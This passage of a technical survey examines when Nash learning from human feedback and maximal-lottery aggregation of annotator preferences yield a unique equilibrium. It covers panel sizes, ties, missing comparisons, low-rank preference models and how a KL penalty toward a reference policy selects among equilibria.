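The support changes at τ(3) = 2, where the Pfaffian of the payoff matrix is 0. When τ(3) is below 2, *b* has positive probability and *c* has none, and when it is above 2, the reverse is true. So a seemingly technical choice, such as whether to take the square root of each margin, can determine which options can be selected.

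The tournament game has some practical advantages. It requires only the winner of each comparison, and a single voter can rarely change it because most majorities are larger than one vote. In simulations with five options, Brandl and colleagues found that voters could manipulate it much less often than the plurality game.

But it can also ignore overwhelming majorities. In an example from the same paper, 49 of 100 voters have the ranking *cab*, 48 have *abc* and 3 have *bca*. The majorities form a cycle, so the tournament game gives each option probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer *a* to *b*. If the game instead uses the majority margins (94 for *a* over *b*, 2 for *b* over *c* and 4 for *c* over *a*), *b*'s probability falls to 0.04 and *c*'s rises to 0.94.

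Efficiency is a more fundamental argument for using the actual margins. A lottery is inefficient if some other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Suppose that a voter prefers lottery q to lottery p when, if we draw one alternative from each, q is more likely than p to give the better one. Adding up these differences in probability over all voters gives the expected margin of q over p. If q were at least as good for everyone and better for someone, this sum would be positive. But no lottery has a positive expected margin over a maximal lottery, so a maximal lottery is always efficient.

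Brandl and colleagues prove that no other payoff function in the family guarantees efficiency. This holds even under a stricter test, in which a voter prefers q only if every utility function that fits their ranking gives q at least as high an expected utility, and some give it a higher one. Their example for the tournament game has five voters and nine options, *a* to *i*. The majorities are so symmetrical that any rule that treats all options alike and depends only on which option wins each pair must give each option probability 1/9. But every voter ranks each of *g*, *h* and *i* directly below one of *d*, *e* and *f*, so moving all the probability from *g*, *h* and *i* to *d*, *e* and *f* makes all five voters better off.

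## When preference data for language models give a unique equilibrium

In an election, the same voters usually compare every pair of candidates. In preference data for language models, a different group of annotators may judge each pair of responses, and the payoff is a win rate instead of a number of votes. There is still exactly one equilibrium if every group has an odd number of members and every member must choose one of the two responses.

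### Panels of different sizes

Suppose three annotators compare *a* with *b* and *a* wins 2–1, five compare *b* with *c* and *b* wins 4–1, and seven compare *c* with *a* and *c* wins 4–3. The win-rate margins are 1/3, 3/5 and 1/7. Multiplying them by 105 gives the odd integers 35, 63 and 15, so the odd-integer theorem applies. The unique equilibrium gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities in the ratio 63:15:35, or about 56%, 13% and 31%.

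If a developer used the raw vote margins of 1, 3 and 1 instead, the equilibrium would also be unique, but it would be (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). Raw counts give more weight to pairs with larger panels.

Even one annotator per pair is enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium, because the data then form a tournament, which always has one. But each majority is one person's answer, so a second round of annotation could produce a very different unique equilibrium.

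Even-sized panels do not always cause trouble. Two annotators who agree give a margin of 1, and six who split 4–2 give 1/3, and both fractions have an odd numerator and denominator. A 3–1 split gives 1/2, which does not. In the following example, four annotators judge each pair, and no pair ties:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| *b* | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
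| *c* | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| *d* | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The equal lottery over *a*, *b* and *c* is an equilibrium. It leaves out *d*, but *d* earns 0 against it because its unanimous win over *c* cancels its 3–1 losses to *a* and *b*. So the equilibrium is not unique, and the equilibria form a segment from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). A fifth strict judgement on every pair would guarantee a single equilibrium.

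### Ties from annotators and judge models

Letting annotators answer "equally good" removes the guarantee of a unique equilibrium, even when every panel has an odd number of annotators. If one of three annotators gives this answer and the other two disagree, the margin is 0. If the other two agree, the margin is 2/3, which has an even numerator.

Discarding the "equally good" answers guarantees a unique equilibrium only if an odd number of strict judgements remains for each pair. It also changes the payoffs, since one strict vote and two ties would then count as a unanimous win.

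The alternative to recording ties is to make every annotator choose. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that if indifferent annotators choose at random, their choices have the same effect on average as half a vote for each response. With unlimited data, forced choices therefore lead to the same equilibria as recorded ties. With an odd number of annotators, forced choices guarantee a unique equilibrium, but when the population is indifferent, chance determines which one. They also warn that annotators may favour the response they see first, and recommend randomizing the order.

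Language models that act as judges have a similar bias. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a model reading two responses in sequence processes them differently, so its verdict can depend on their order. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect, but the outputs remain highly asymmetric.

If a judge's verdict depends on the order of the responses, one remedy is to query it once in each order and average the verdicts. This makes the payoff matrix skew-symmetric but, as with a panel of two judges, allows ties. The margin is 1 or −1 if the judge picks the same response both times, and 0 if it picks whichever response comes first. A judge that always picked the first response would produce a matrix of zeros, and every lottery would be an equilibrium.

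Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts avoids most exact ties. If the judge's probability for *a* is 0.8 when *a* comes first and 0.3 when *a* comes second, the average is 0.55 and the margin is 0.1.

Without averaging, the game may not be symmetric, in which case the uniqueness theorems for symmetric games do not apply. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that several preference models in use do not guarantee that the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1.

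### Missing comparisons

Twenty responses form 190 pairs, and annotators rarely judge all of them. Halpern and colleagues note that feedback data cover only a sparse set of comparisons. If a developer enters 0 for each missing pair, the game treats that pair as an exact tie.

If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, the equilibrium is never unique. Mixing an equilibrium of each group on its own, in any proportion, gives an equilibrium of the whole game, because the payoffs between the groups are zero.

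A single missing comparison can also matter. Brill, Freeman and Conitzer (2021), in *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)*, give an example in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *d*, while *a* ties with *c* and *b* ties with *d*. The comparison between *a* and *d* is missing.

| Result of *a* against *d* | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| *a* wins | *a* with probability at least 1/2, otherwise *c* |
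| entered as 0 | *a* with probability at least 1/2, otherwise *c* |
| *d* wins | any mixture of (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) |

Entering 0 therefore excludes *b* and *d*, although the missing comparison could have brought both of them in.

A more cautious approach is to consider every way of filling in the missing comparisons, assuming each must have a winner. A response is a possible member of the bipartisan set if the set includes it under at least one of these ways, and a necessary member if the set includes it under all of them. There are more than a million ways to fill in just 20 missing comparisons.

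Brill, Freeman and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a response is a possible member of the bipartisan set is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is a necessary member is coNP-complete. The same results hold for the essential set when missing comparisons can also be ties, and when a missing payoff can be any number between −1 and 1.

The proof for the essential set converts a logical formula into a set of comparisons:

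- Each variable becomes a ring of six responses with one missing comparison. Deciding it one way restricts the ring's equilibria to three alternate members, and deciding it the other way restricts them to the other three. These two results represent "true" and "false".
- Each clause of the formula becomes a response that drops out of the essential set if at least one of its variables has the right value.
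- A final response loses to every clause response, and it belongs to the essential set only if all of them drop out.

Finding a way to include the final response therefore means finding values that make the formula true. The proof for the bipartisan set is harder because it can't use ties.

Solvers for mixed-integer programs can still handle small cases. On random games with ties, Brill and colleagues found that such a program soon outperformed brute-force search as the number of options grew. For the bipartisan set, the solver can find the highest and lowest probability that a response receives across all ways of filling the gaps in the data. If the highest is positive, the response is a possible member, and if the lowest is positive, it is a necessary one. The second test depends on uniqueness, because if a game had several equilibria, one might leave out a response that another used.

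Developers can also estimate the missing entries. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparisons of AI agents in which each voter sees only a few agents, and corrects the estimates for bias caused by prediction errors. The paper also adds a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique. The error in the equilibrium is then at most the error in the payoff matrix divided by the strength of the penalty. This bound grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, because without a penalty a tiny error in the matrix can move the equilibrium a long way.

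### Learned preference models

A learned preference model can supply a real-valued margin for every pair of responses, but this alone doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. The generic argument guarantees one with probability 1 if the margins come from a probability density over all skew-symmetric matrices. But a model calculates its margins from features of the responses, which can confine the matrices to a set of measure zero, where the argument doesn't apply.

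The simplest case is two responses with the same features. They have the same margin against every response, so they act as exact duplicates even if their wording differs. For example, if the only feature were whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, all correct responses would tie and any mixture of them would be an equilibrium.

The model of Zhang and colleagues represents each response by a list of 2k numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score for each pair of responses from their embeddings. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 runs of the language model, whereas a model that reads responses in pairs needs 4,950. If k is large enough, the method can represent any skew-symmetric matrix. In the paper's tests, it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a standard reward model did no better than guessing.

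More recent training methods, including those in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), use the same kind of score. The score matrix has rank at most 2k, however many responses there are. If the scores themselves are the payoffs, this low rank often produces infinitely many equilibria.

### Responses as points in a plane

When k = 1, each response is a point in the plane. The score of a response at v = (v₁, v₂) over one at w = (w₁, w₂) is the cross product

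s(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it around the origin. A standard reward model is a special case in which each response is at (r, 1), where r is its reward, and the score for a pair of responses is the difference between their rewards.

The score of a lottery against a response depends only on the lottery's average point, which is the sum of the points weighted by their probabilities. If this average is the origin, the lottery scores 0 against everything, so it is an equilibrium. Any other average point loses to the responses on its clockwise side. If the points surround the origin, there are always some responses on that side, so *the equilibria are exactly the weightings that balance at the origin.*

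The four-annotator example fits this description. Put *a* at (1, 0), *b* at (0, 1), *c* at (−1, −1) and *d* at (−1, 1). The scores are then exactly twice the margins in the table. A lottery balances at the origin if

- horizontally, p(*a*) = p(*c*) + p(*d*)
- vertically, p(*b*) + p(*d*) = p(*c*).

Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 brings the total to three equations in four unknowns. This leaves one degree of freedom, so the equilibria form a segment. With n responses around the origin there are still only three equations, so the set of equilibria has dimension n − 3 and is a single point only when n = 3.

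If all the points lie within less than half a turn around the origin, the response furthest clockwise beats all the others, so it is a Condorcet winner. The equilibrium is then unique unless another response lies in exactly the same direction.

If n responses have independent, uniformly random directions, the probability that all the others lie in the half-turn anticlockwise from a given response is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This can be true of only one response at a time, so a Condorcet winner exists with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹, the same as in a random game. But when there is no Condorcet winner, ten responses give a seven-dimensional set of equilibria, whereas a random game has just one equilibrium. Real embeddings are unlikely to be this evenly spread. If people mostly agree on quality, the points will lie close to the arrangement of a reward model, which has a Condorcet winner.

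For larger k, the same reasoning applies in 2k dimensions. When the points surround the origin, the set of equilibria has dimension n − 2k − 1. For k = 4 and n = 64 responses, the dimension is 55. A unique equilibrium can use at most 2k + 1 responses, because the matrix restricted to its support must have rank one less than the size of the support.

### Converting scores to probabilities

Zhang and colleagues convert a score s to a win probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the payoff is the win probability, as in standard NLHF, the margins are not proportional to the scores, and the payoff matrix usually has a higher rank.

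In the example, a score of 1 becomes a margin of 0.462, and a score of 2 becomes 0.762. The logistic function compresses large scores, so *d*'s win over *c* no longer makes up for its losses to *a* and *b*. Against the equal lottery over *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* now wins 47.3% of the time instead of 50%, and the equal lottery is the only equilibrium.

The Pfaffians are nonzero for almost all embeddings, so if the embeddings are drawn from a probability density, the equilibrium is unique with probability 1. This result doesn't cover responses with identical embeddings. Each Pfaffian is a real-analytic function of the embeddings, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. To show that it isn't zero everywhere, take embeddings with no tied pairs and multiply them by increasingly large numbers. The margins approach 1 and −1, so the Pfaffian approaches that of a tournament,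 which is an odd integer.

The equilibrium may be unique by only a small margin. If all the scores in the example were ten times smaller, *d* would win 49.996% of the time against the equal lottery. Training would need extremely precise estimates to distinguish this from a tie.

The choice of payoff therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues' training method, General Preference Optimization, uses the scores directly as payoffs, so its payoff matrix keeps the low rank.

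### Condorcet winners and the no-tie assumption

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves a uniqueness theorem for NLHF that needs no information about odd panels or ranks. If no two distinct responses tie, an equilibrium in which the policy always gives the same response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that equilibrium is then the only one.

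The "only if" part requires the assumption that there are no ties. If two responses tie with each other and beat all the rest, always giving either one is an equilibrium, although neither is a Condorcet winner. Without ties, any response that isn't a Condorcet winner loses to some other response, so always giving it can't be an equilibrium.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the theorem implies that every equilibrium is mixed, but not that the equilibrium is unique. The four-annotator example satisfies the no-tie assumption and has infinitely many equilibria. The assumption rules out a zero Pfaffian for pairs of responses, but not for sets of four or more.

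The paper justifies the no-tie assumption by noting that it always holds when the number of annotators is odd. An odd number of annotators also makes the mixed equilibrium unique, which the no-tie assumption alone does not guarantee.

The paper also proves that, without ties, every equilibrium uses only responses in the top cycle. If the top cycle has three members, the equilibrium is unique and uses all of them. If it has four, an equilibrium may leave one out, and the example shows that there may be more than one equilibrium.

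Cases without a Condorcet winner could be common when there are many possible responses. The paper considers a fixed number of annotators whose random rankings tend to favour responses with higher weights, with a bounded ratio between the largest and smallest weights. The probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses n grows, falling roughly as 1/√n with three annotators. In this model, uniqueness usually has to follow from an odd number of annotators or from generic margins.

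### Transformed payoffs

Shi and colleagues study games in which the payoff is a function Ψ(t) of the win probability t. The standard choice is Ψ(t) = t. They assume that no two alternatives tie, and they study the first player's strategy because the transformed game may not be symmetric.

They prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner, as its unique solution, if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when t ≥ 1/2
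- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2.

So Ψ doesn't have to be an increasing function, as long as it keeps wins and losses on the correct sides of Ψ(1/2).

A stronger property is Smith consistency, which requires every solution to use only responses in the top cycle, also known as the Smith set. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, this holds if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2 and

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

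The equation means that the game is symmetric after subtracting a constant from every payoff. If a loss lowers the payoff more than a win raises it, the first player may leave the top cycle to avoid a cycle the opponent is playing. If a win has the larger effect, the first player gains on average from playing in the same cycle as the opponent, and may have to follow an opponent who sometimes leaves the top cycle. A preference model can cause the same problem if its probabilities for the two orders of a pair don't sum to 1.

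Smith consistency doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. The standard payoff satisfies both conditions but gives infinitely many equilibria in the four-annotator example. The log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), also satisfies them for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But for a model with a logistic output, it converts the probabilities back into scores, which restores the low rank and, with it, the many equilibria. The win-or-loss payoff is Smith consistent and, without ties, always gives a unique equilibrium, although it is discontinuous at 1/2.

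Shi and colleagues also ask whether a payoff can make the unique equilibrium equal to a chosen target policy. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, for example, we might want the model to give them with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. More generally, let π be a target that gives every one of n responses a positive probability. The theorem makes two assumptions about the payoff matrix:

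1. Every diagonal entry is the same constant C, which doesn't depend on π or n.
2. The payoff for response i against a different response j is f(πᵢ/πⱼ), where f is a smooth function that doesn't depend on π or n.

The second assumption reflects what can be learned from comparisons. In the standard reward model, the odds that people prefer i to j determine the ratio of i's target probability to j's, but not the probabilities themselves.

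*No payoff matrix of this form makes π the unique solution for every positive target π.* If the solution is unique and uses every response, all the opponent's choices must give the same payoff. By varying the target slightly and considering at least five responses, the proof shows that the off-diagonal payoffs must have the form

C + K(πⱼ/πᵢ + n − 1)

for some constant K. If K is not 0, this depends on n, which the second assumption forbids. If K is 0, all the payoffs are equal and every policy is a solution.

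A suitable matrix exists if the payoffs may depend on n, but n is the number of possible responses to a prompt, which is enormous and usually unknown. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous function that isn't smooth could work, and whether adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy would help.

Kaplansky observed that a symmetric game with an even number of responses cannot have a unique equilibrium that uses all of them. This obstacle is simpler and doesn't depend on either assumption.

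## How a penalty towards a reference policy selects one equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback, as Munos and colleagues proposed it, adds to the original game a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. It trains towards the equilibrium of this penalised game, which is unique even if people are evenly divided on every pair of responses. As the penalty weakens, this equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery, and the reference policy determines which one.

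### The penalised game

For a single prompt, let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′, and let μ be the reference policy. Munos and colleagues define the penalised payoff as

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

The weight of the penalty is τ > 0. The KL divergence KL(π, μ) is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)) over all responses y. It is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π uses a response that μ never gives. Each player's penalty for departing from the reference is subtracted from its own payoff and added to the opponent's, so the two payoffs still sum to 1. A policy is an equilibrium policy if its penalised payoff is at least 1/2 against every opposing policy.

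Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is usually most accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and developers may already know that the reference policy is safe.

The equilibrium is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex in π, which means that the average of two different policies has a smaller divergence than the average of their two divergences. The lowest payoff that π can receive is

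−τ KL(π, μ) + min over π′ of [P(π ≻ π′) + τ KL(π′, μ)].

The second term is a minimum of functions that are linear in π, so its value at the average of two policies is at least the average of its two values. For the first term, the same comparison is strict whenever the policies differ. If two different policies both had the best worst case, their average would therefore have a better one, which is impossible. Ties affect only the second term, so they can't create another equilibrium.

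The argument extends beyond KL divergence. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon et al., 2026) proves that the equilibrium exists and is unique for a broader class of convex penalties.

### What the penalty costs

In equilibrium, each policy is the best response to a copy of itself. Maximising the penalised payoff gives

π_τ(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) / Z,

where P(y ≻ π_τ) is the win rate of response y against the equilibrium policy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

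The exponential is never 0, so every response that the reference policy can give keeps a positive probability. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same result for multi-turn conversations.

Suppose everyone prefers response *a* to response *b*. The only maximal lottery chooses *a* with certainty. In the penalised game, *a*'s win rate is always 1/2 higher than *b*'s, so the equilibrium odds of *a* against *b* are the reference odds multiplied by e^(1/(2τ)). With τ = 0.1, this factor is about 148. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the equilibrium still gives *b* 0.7% of the time. If the reference policy gives *b* 99% of the time, the equilibrium gives *b* 40% of the time.

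The penalised equilibrium is therefore generally not a maximal lottery. It has the same support as the reference policy, possibly with an even number of responses, so its support can't be used to identify the bipartisan set or the essential set. The ratio π_τ(y)/μ(y) is more informative than π_τ(y) itself, because a response with a higher ratio has a higher win rate against the equilibrium policy.

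We can also limit how badly the penalised equilibrium does in the original game. Its penalised payoff against a rival that always gives y is at least 1/2, and that rival's divergence from the reference is log(1/μ(y)). So

P(π_τ ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 − τ log(1/μ(y)).

If τ = 0.01 and the reference gives y one time in a thousand, the equilibrium policy wins at least 43% of the time against y. But the bound is uninformative for most long responses. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and 200 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have a joint probability of about e⁻¹⁰², which puts the bound below 0. A good response that the reference almost never gives can therefore beat the equilibrium policy by a wide margin.

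### The limit as the penalty vanishes

Let q be any maximal lottery of the original game, and assume that the reference gives every response a positive probability. Since q never loses on average,

P(π_τ ≻ q) ≤ 1/2.

Since π_τ is an equilibrium policy of the penalised game,

P(π_τ ≻ q) − τ KL(π_τ, μ) + τ KL(q, μ) ≥ 1/2.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second and dividing by τ gives

KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(q, μ).

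So for every τ, the penalised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference μ as any maximal lottery is. If μ is itself a maximal lottery, we can take q = μ, and the penalised equilibrium is then μ too.

The bound on losses implies that any limit of the policies π_τ as τ approaches 0 wins at least half the time against every response, so the limit is a maximal lottery. The inequality above implies that no maximal lottery has a smaller KL divergence from the reference. Only one maximal lottery can attain the minimum, because the set of maximal lotteries is convex and KL divergence is strictly convex. The policies therefore converge to that lottery, which is called the KL projection of the reference onto the set.

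*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) relates this to a known fact about linear programs. If we add an entropy bonus to a linear program with many solutions and shrink the bonus towards zero, the solution approaches whichever of the original solutions has the highest entropy.

The limit uses every option in the essential set. Suppose it left out an option y that some other maximal lottery q uses. If we move a small fraction s of the way towards q, y contributes roughly s · q(y) · log s to the change in divergence. For small enough s, this negative term outweighs any positive changes, which are at most proportional to s. The move would therefore bring us closer to the reference, but the limit is already the closest maximal lottery. So a reference that gives every option some probability affects how often the limit uses each member of the essential set, but it can't remove any of them.

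The four-option example with no tied pair has the maximal lotteries (1 − 3t, 6t − 1, 1 − 4t, t), with t between 1/6 and 1/4. The projection is the point where the derivative of the KL divergence along this segment is 0:

−3 log(p(*a*)/μ(*a*)) + 6 log(p(*b*)/μ(*b*)) − 4 log(p(*c*)/μ(*c*)) + log(p(*d*)/μ(*d*)) = 0.

Solving this for three references gives:

| Reference probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Limit |
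|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.377, 0.245, 0.170, 0.208 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.273, 0.454, 0.031, 0.242 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.450, 0.101, 0.266, 0.183 |

With a uniform reference over n options, KL(p, μ) is log n minus the entropy of p, which measures how evenly p spreads its probability. The first row is therefore the maximal lottery with the highest entropy. In the other rows, changing the reference moves *b*'s probability from 10% to 45% while the votes stay the same.

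A different penalty can select a different lottery. The proof of the limit also works for the squared distance from the reference, which is the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))² over the responses. With the reference in the second row, the closest point by this measure is the endpoint (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4), which gives *c* probability 0. KL divergence guarantees that every response in the essential set has positive probability in the limit, because its slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches 0. The slope of squared distance stays finite, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

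### Near ties

Votes rarely balance exactly in data, so the penalty's behavior near a balance matters. In the four-option example without a penalty, a tiny change in *a*'s margin over *b* can move *b*'s probability from about 1/2 to 0. With a penalty, the effect of that change depends on its size relative to τ.

Let δ be the change in *a*'s margin over *b*, measured as a share of the voters. If δ and τ both approach 0 in a fixed ratio, the equilibrium still approaches a point on the segment, but the right-hand side of the equation above becomes −3δ/(2τ) instead of 0. With a uniform reference, this gives:

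| δ/τ | Limiting probability of *b* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0 | 24.5% |
| −1 | 28% |
| −10 | 48% |

The penalty therefore treats margins that differ from a balance by much less than τ almost as if they balanced exactly.

An error bound similar to the one Ma and colleagues proved for their penalty holds here. If p and q are the penalised equilibria for two margin matrices whose entries differ by at most δ, the absolute differences between their probabilities sum to at most δ/(2τ). We derive this from the equilibrium formula by taking the difference of the logarithms of p and q, multiplying by p − q and summing over the responses, which cancels the skew-symmetric part. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness by a similar calculation, in which the win rates cancel and only KL divergences remain.

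A larger τ therefore protects against small errors in the preference model but moves the policy further from a maximal lottery.

### Reaching the limit in training

The limit describes what happens to the equilibrium as τ shrinks. Training still has to find that equilibrium, which gets harder as τ shrinks.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference. The mixture multiplies a power of one policy's probabilities by a power of the other's and rescales the result. Each step then raises the mixture's probability for responses with a high win rate against it. After T steps with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the trained policy is at most

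8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps when τ = 0.1 and about 8 million when τ = 0.01. It assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for each response, which no language model has.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves that simple self-play converges for models whose parameters affect many responses at once, if the penalty is strong enough relative to properties of the model. The guarantee doesn't cover weaker penalties, and training with them may be unstable.

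Leal's experiments with Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, show this instability. As the weight of a fixed penalty fell, the policies at first moved towards the maximum-entropy equilibrium, as the theory predicts. But below a weight of about 0.2, they began to cycle and became much easier to exploit.

### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference

If the reference determines which equilibrium the penalty selects, a developer could choose the reference to get a particular equilibrium. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this on Kuhn poker and four small matrix games, with 20 random seeds per game. Each game has a line of equilibria along which one probability varies. In Kuhn poker, that probability is how often the first player bluffs with the lowest card, which ranges from 0 to 1/3.

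Leal targeted nine equilibria along each line by using each one as the reference. When the reference stayed fixed, the trained policy missed the target probability by 0.002 on average. When training periodically reset the reference to the current policy, the average error was 0.007. The policy's starting point made little difference. In Kuhn poker, a policy that started at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with a reference at 0.30 ended at 0.300, and one that started at 0.30 with a reference at 0.05 ended at 0.050.

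If a fixed reference policy is already an equilibrium of the original game, it is also the equilibrium of the penalised matrix game. This follows from the inequality for KL divergences, which extends to asymmetric games if we add the two players' divergences. The experiment with fixed references therefore mainly confirms that the training algorithm can find this equilibrium. It also requires the developer to know an equilibrium before training begins.

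Leal ran a harder test with 75 references away from equilibrium, made by mixing an equilibrium with the uniform policy in different proportions. The trained policies' positions differed from the KL projection by 0.012 on average. But keeping such a reference fixed made the policies exploitable. In Kuhn poker, the two players together could have gained between 0.08 and 0.25 by switching to their best responses, while the game is worth only 1/18 (about 0.056) to the player with the advantage. The loss was lowest at a penalty weight of 0.35, and training became unstable at 0.25.

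Steering also failed near some boundaries. In one matrix game, with periodic resets, a request for 0.32 produced 0.186, which is a different equilibrium. In a sixth game with a two-dimensional set of equilibria, the average error was 0.0012 for 15 of the 21 targets but 0.139 for the six nearest one boundary.

The step size also mattered. With the original settings, runs on one game ended close to an equilibrium but at widely scattered points along the line. A single run would have appeared to converge but would have been misleading about which equilibrium the penalty selects.

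These games have between two and twelve decision points, and Leal calculated every payoff exactly. Leal compares the reference policy to the one used in training language models, but didn't test a language model. In language model training, payoffs are noisy estimates and nobody can list the equilibria.

### Letting the pretrained model break ties

In NLHF, the reference is usually a pretrained language model further trained on example answers. Its probabilities determine how the penalised equilibrium splits between tied responses. If people are exactly evenly divided between two responses, and the reference gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the penalised equilibrium does the same, however weak or strong the penalty. The preference data don't affect this split because the two responses have equal win rates.

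One argument for this rule is that training should change a model only where people's preferences give a reason to. The preference data don't favour a 50–50 split over a 90–10 split, so there is no evidence that moving the model from one to the other would improve it.

If several wordings of an answer have the same margins against everything, the equilibrium divides their total probability in the same proportions as the reference does. That total doesn't depend on how the reference splits its own probability among the wordings. For example, if the reference gives an answer 30%, the answer's total in equilibrium is the same whether one wording has all 30% or ten wordings have 3% each.

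There is also evidence that penalties improve language models in practice. Tang and colleagues added them to a self-play method that had none and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a baseline model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 38.8% to 43.7% for a LLaMA model with 8 billion, and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model with 2 billion. The penalties may have helped by keeping the models away from responses that the preference model misjudged, so these gains don't show that the reference is a good way to break ties.

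In the Mistral and LLaMA models, increasing the KL penalty used here, KL(π, μ), raised the win rate before adjusting for length. Increasing the reverse penalty, KL(μ, π), made the responses shorter.

The main objection is that nobody chose the reference policy's probabilities as a fair way to settle disagreements. If people are evenly divided between two answers to a political question, the frequency of each view in the training text may determine which one users see nine times out of ten. Repeated text in the training data can also affect the reference policy's probabilities, so the rule isn't protected against every kind of duplication. With a positive penalty, the reference influences more than ties. In the earlier example, the policy gave a response 40% of the time even though nobody preferred it.

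### Maximum entropy and duplicates

A uniform reference avoids relying on a model's habits. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed the maximum-entropy equilibrium for a different purpose, comparing AI agents by their match results. They objected that multiple equilibria force the user to choose between them and make the results harder to interpret. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is unique and, in their words, "maximally indifferent" between players with the same empirical performance.

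They also wanted an evaluation that doesn't change when someone adds a copy of an agent. In their example, three agents beat each other in a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each 1/3. After they copy the third agent, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives the two copies 1/6 each, so their total is still 1/3. Averaging each agent's results is affected by the copy, and wrongly makes the agent that beats both copies look better than the others.

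This invariance fails when the original game has several equilibria, although Balduzzi and colleagues state it as a general theorem. Suppose x and y tie, x beats z by 1, and y beats z by 3. Every mixture of x and y is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest entropy gives each 1/2. If we add a copy of y, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives x, y and the copy 1/3 each, so the total for y and its copy rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Their method rates each agent by its average result against the equilibrium, and z's rating falls from −2 to −7/3.

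The proof shows that dividing an agent's probability in an equilibrium among the agent's copies gives another equilibrium. This isn't enough to prove the result, because the equilibrium with the highest entropy before copying may not correspond to the one with the highest entropy afterwards. If the original equilibrium is unique, as in the cycle, this problem can't occur and the result holds.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the claim for zero-sum games but shows that in other games, copying an action can change which equilibrium maximum entropy selects. In its example, two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If we duplicate the action of going straight, that equilibrium has the lowest entropy, and the rule selects one in which one driver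 always swerves and the other never does.

The failure with tied responses is a serious problem for language models. If two answers are tied for best, and one has ten possible wordings while the other has a thousand, maximum entropy over exact wordings gives the second answer 99% of the probability. The number of ways to phrase an answer is no better a reason for choosing it than its frequency in the training text.

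*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticizes invariance to copies because it prevents users from giving an important task more weight by including it several times. A reference policy avoids this problem, because a developer can set each task's weight directly and still divide it among several wordings of the task.

Another argument for maximum entropy is that a more varied policy might do better against imperfect opponents. Leal compared a maximum-entropy policy with one from a standard method that averages past policies. In Kuhn poker, the maximum-entropy policy did at least as well against all 25 opponents tested, but its advantage was less than 0.02. In each of two matrix games, the other policy did better against 17 of the 25. These results give little reason to prefer maximum entropy in general.

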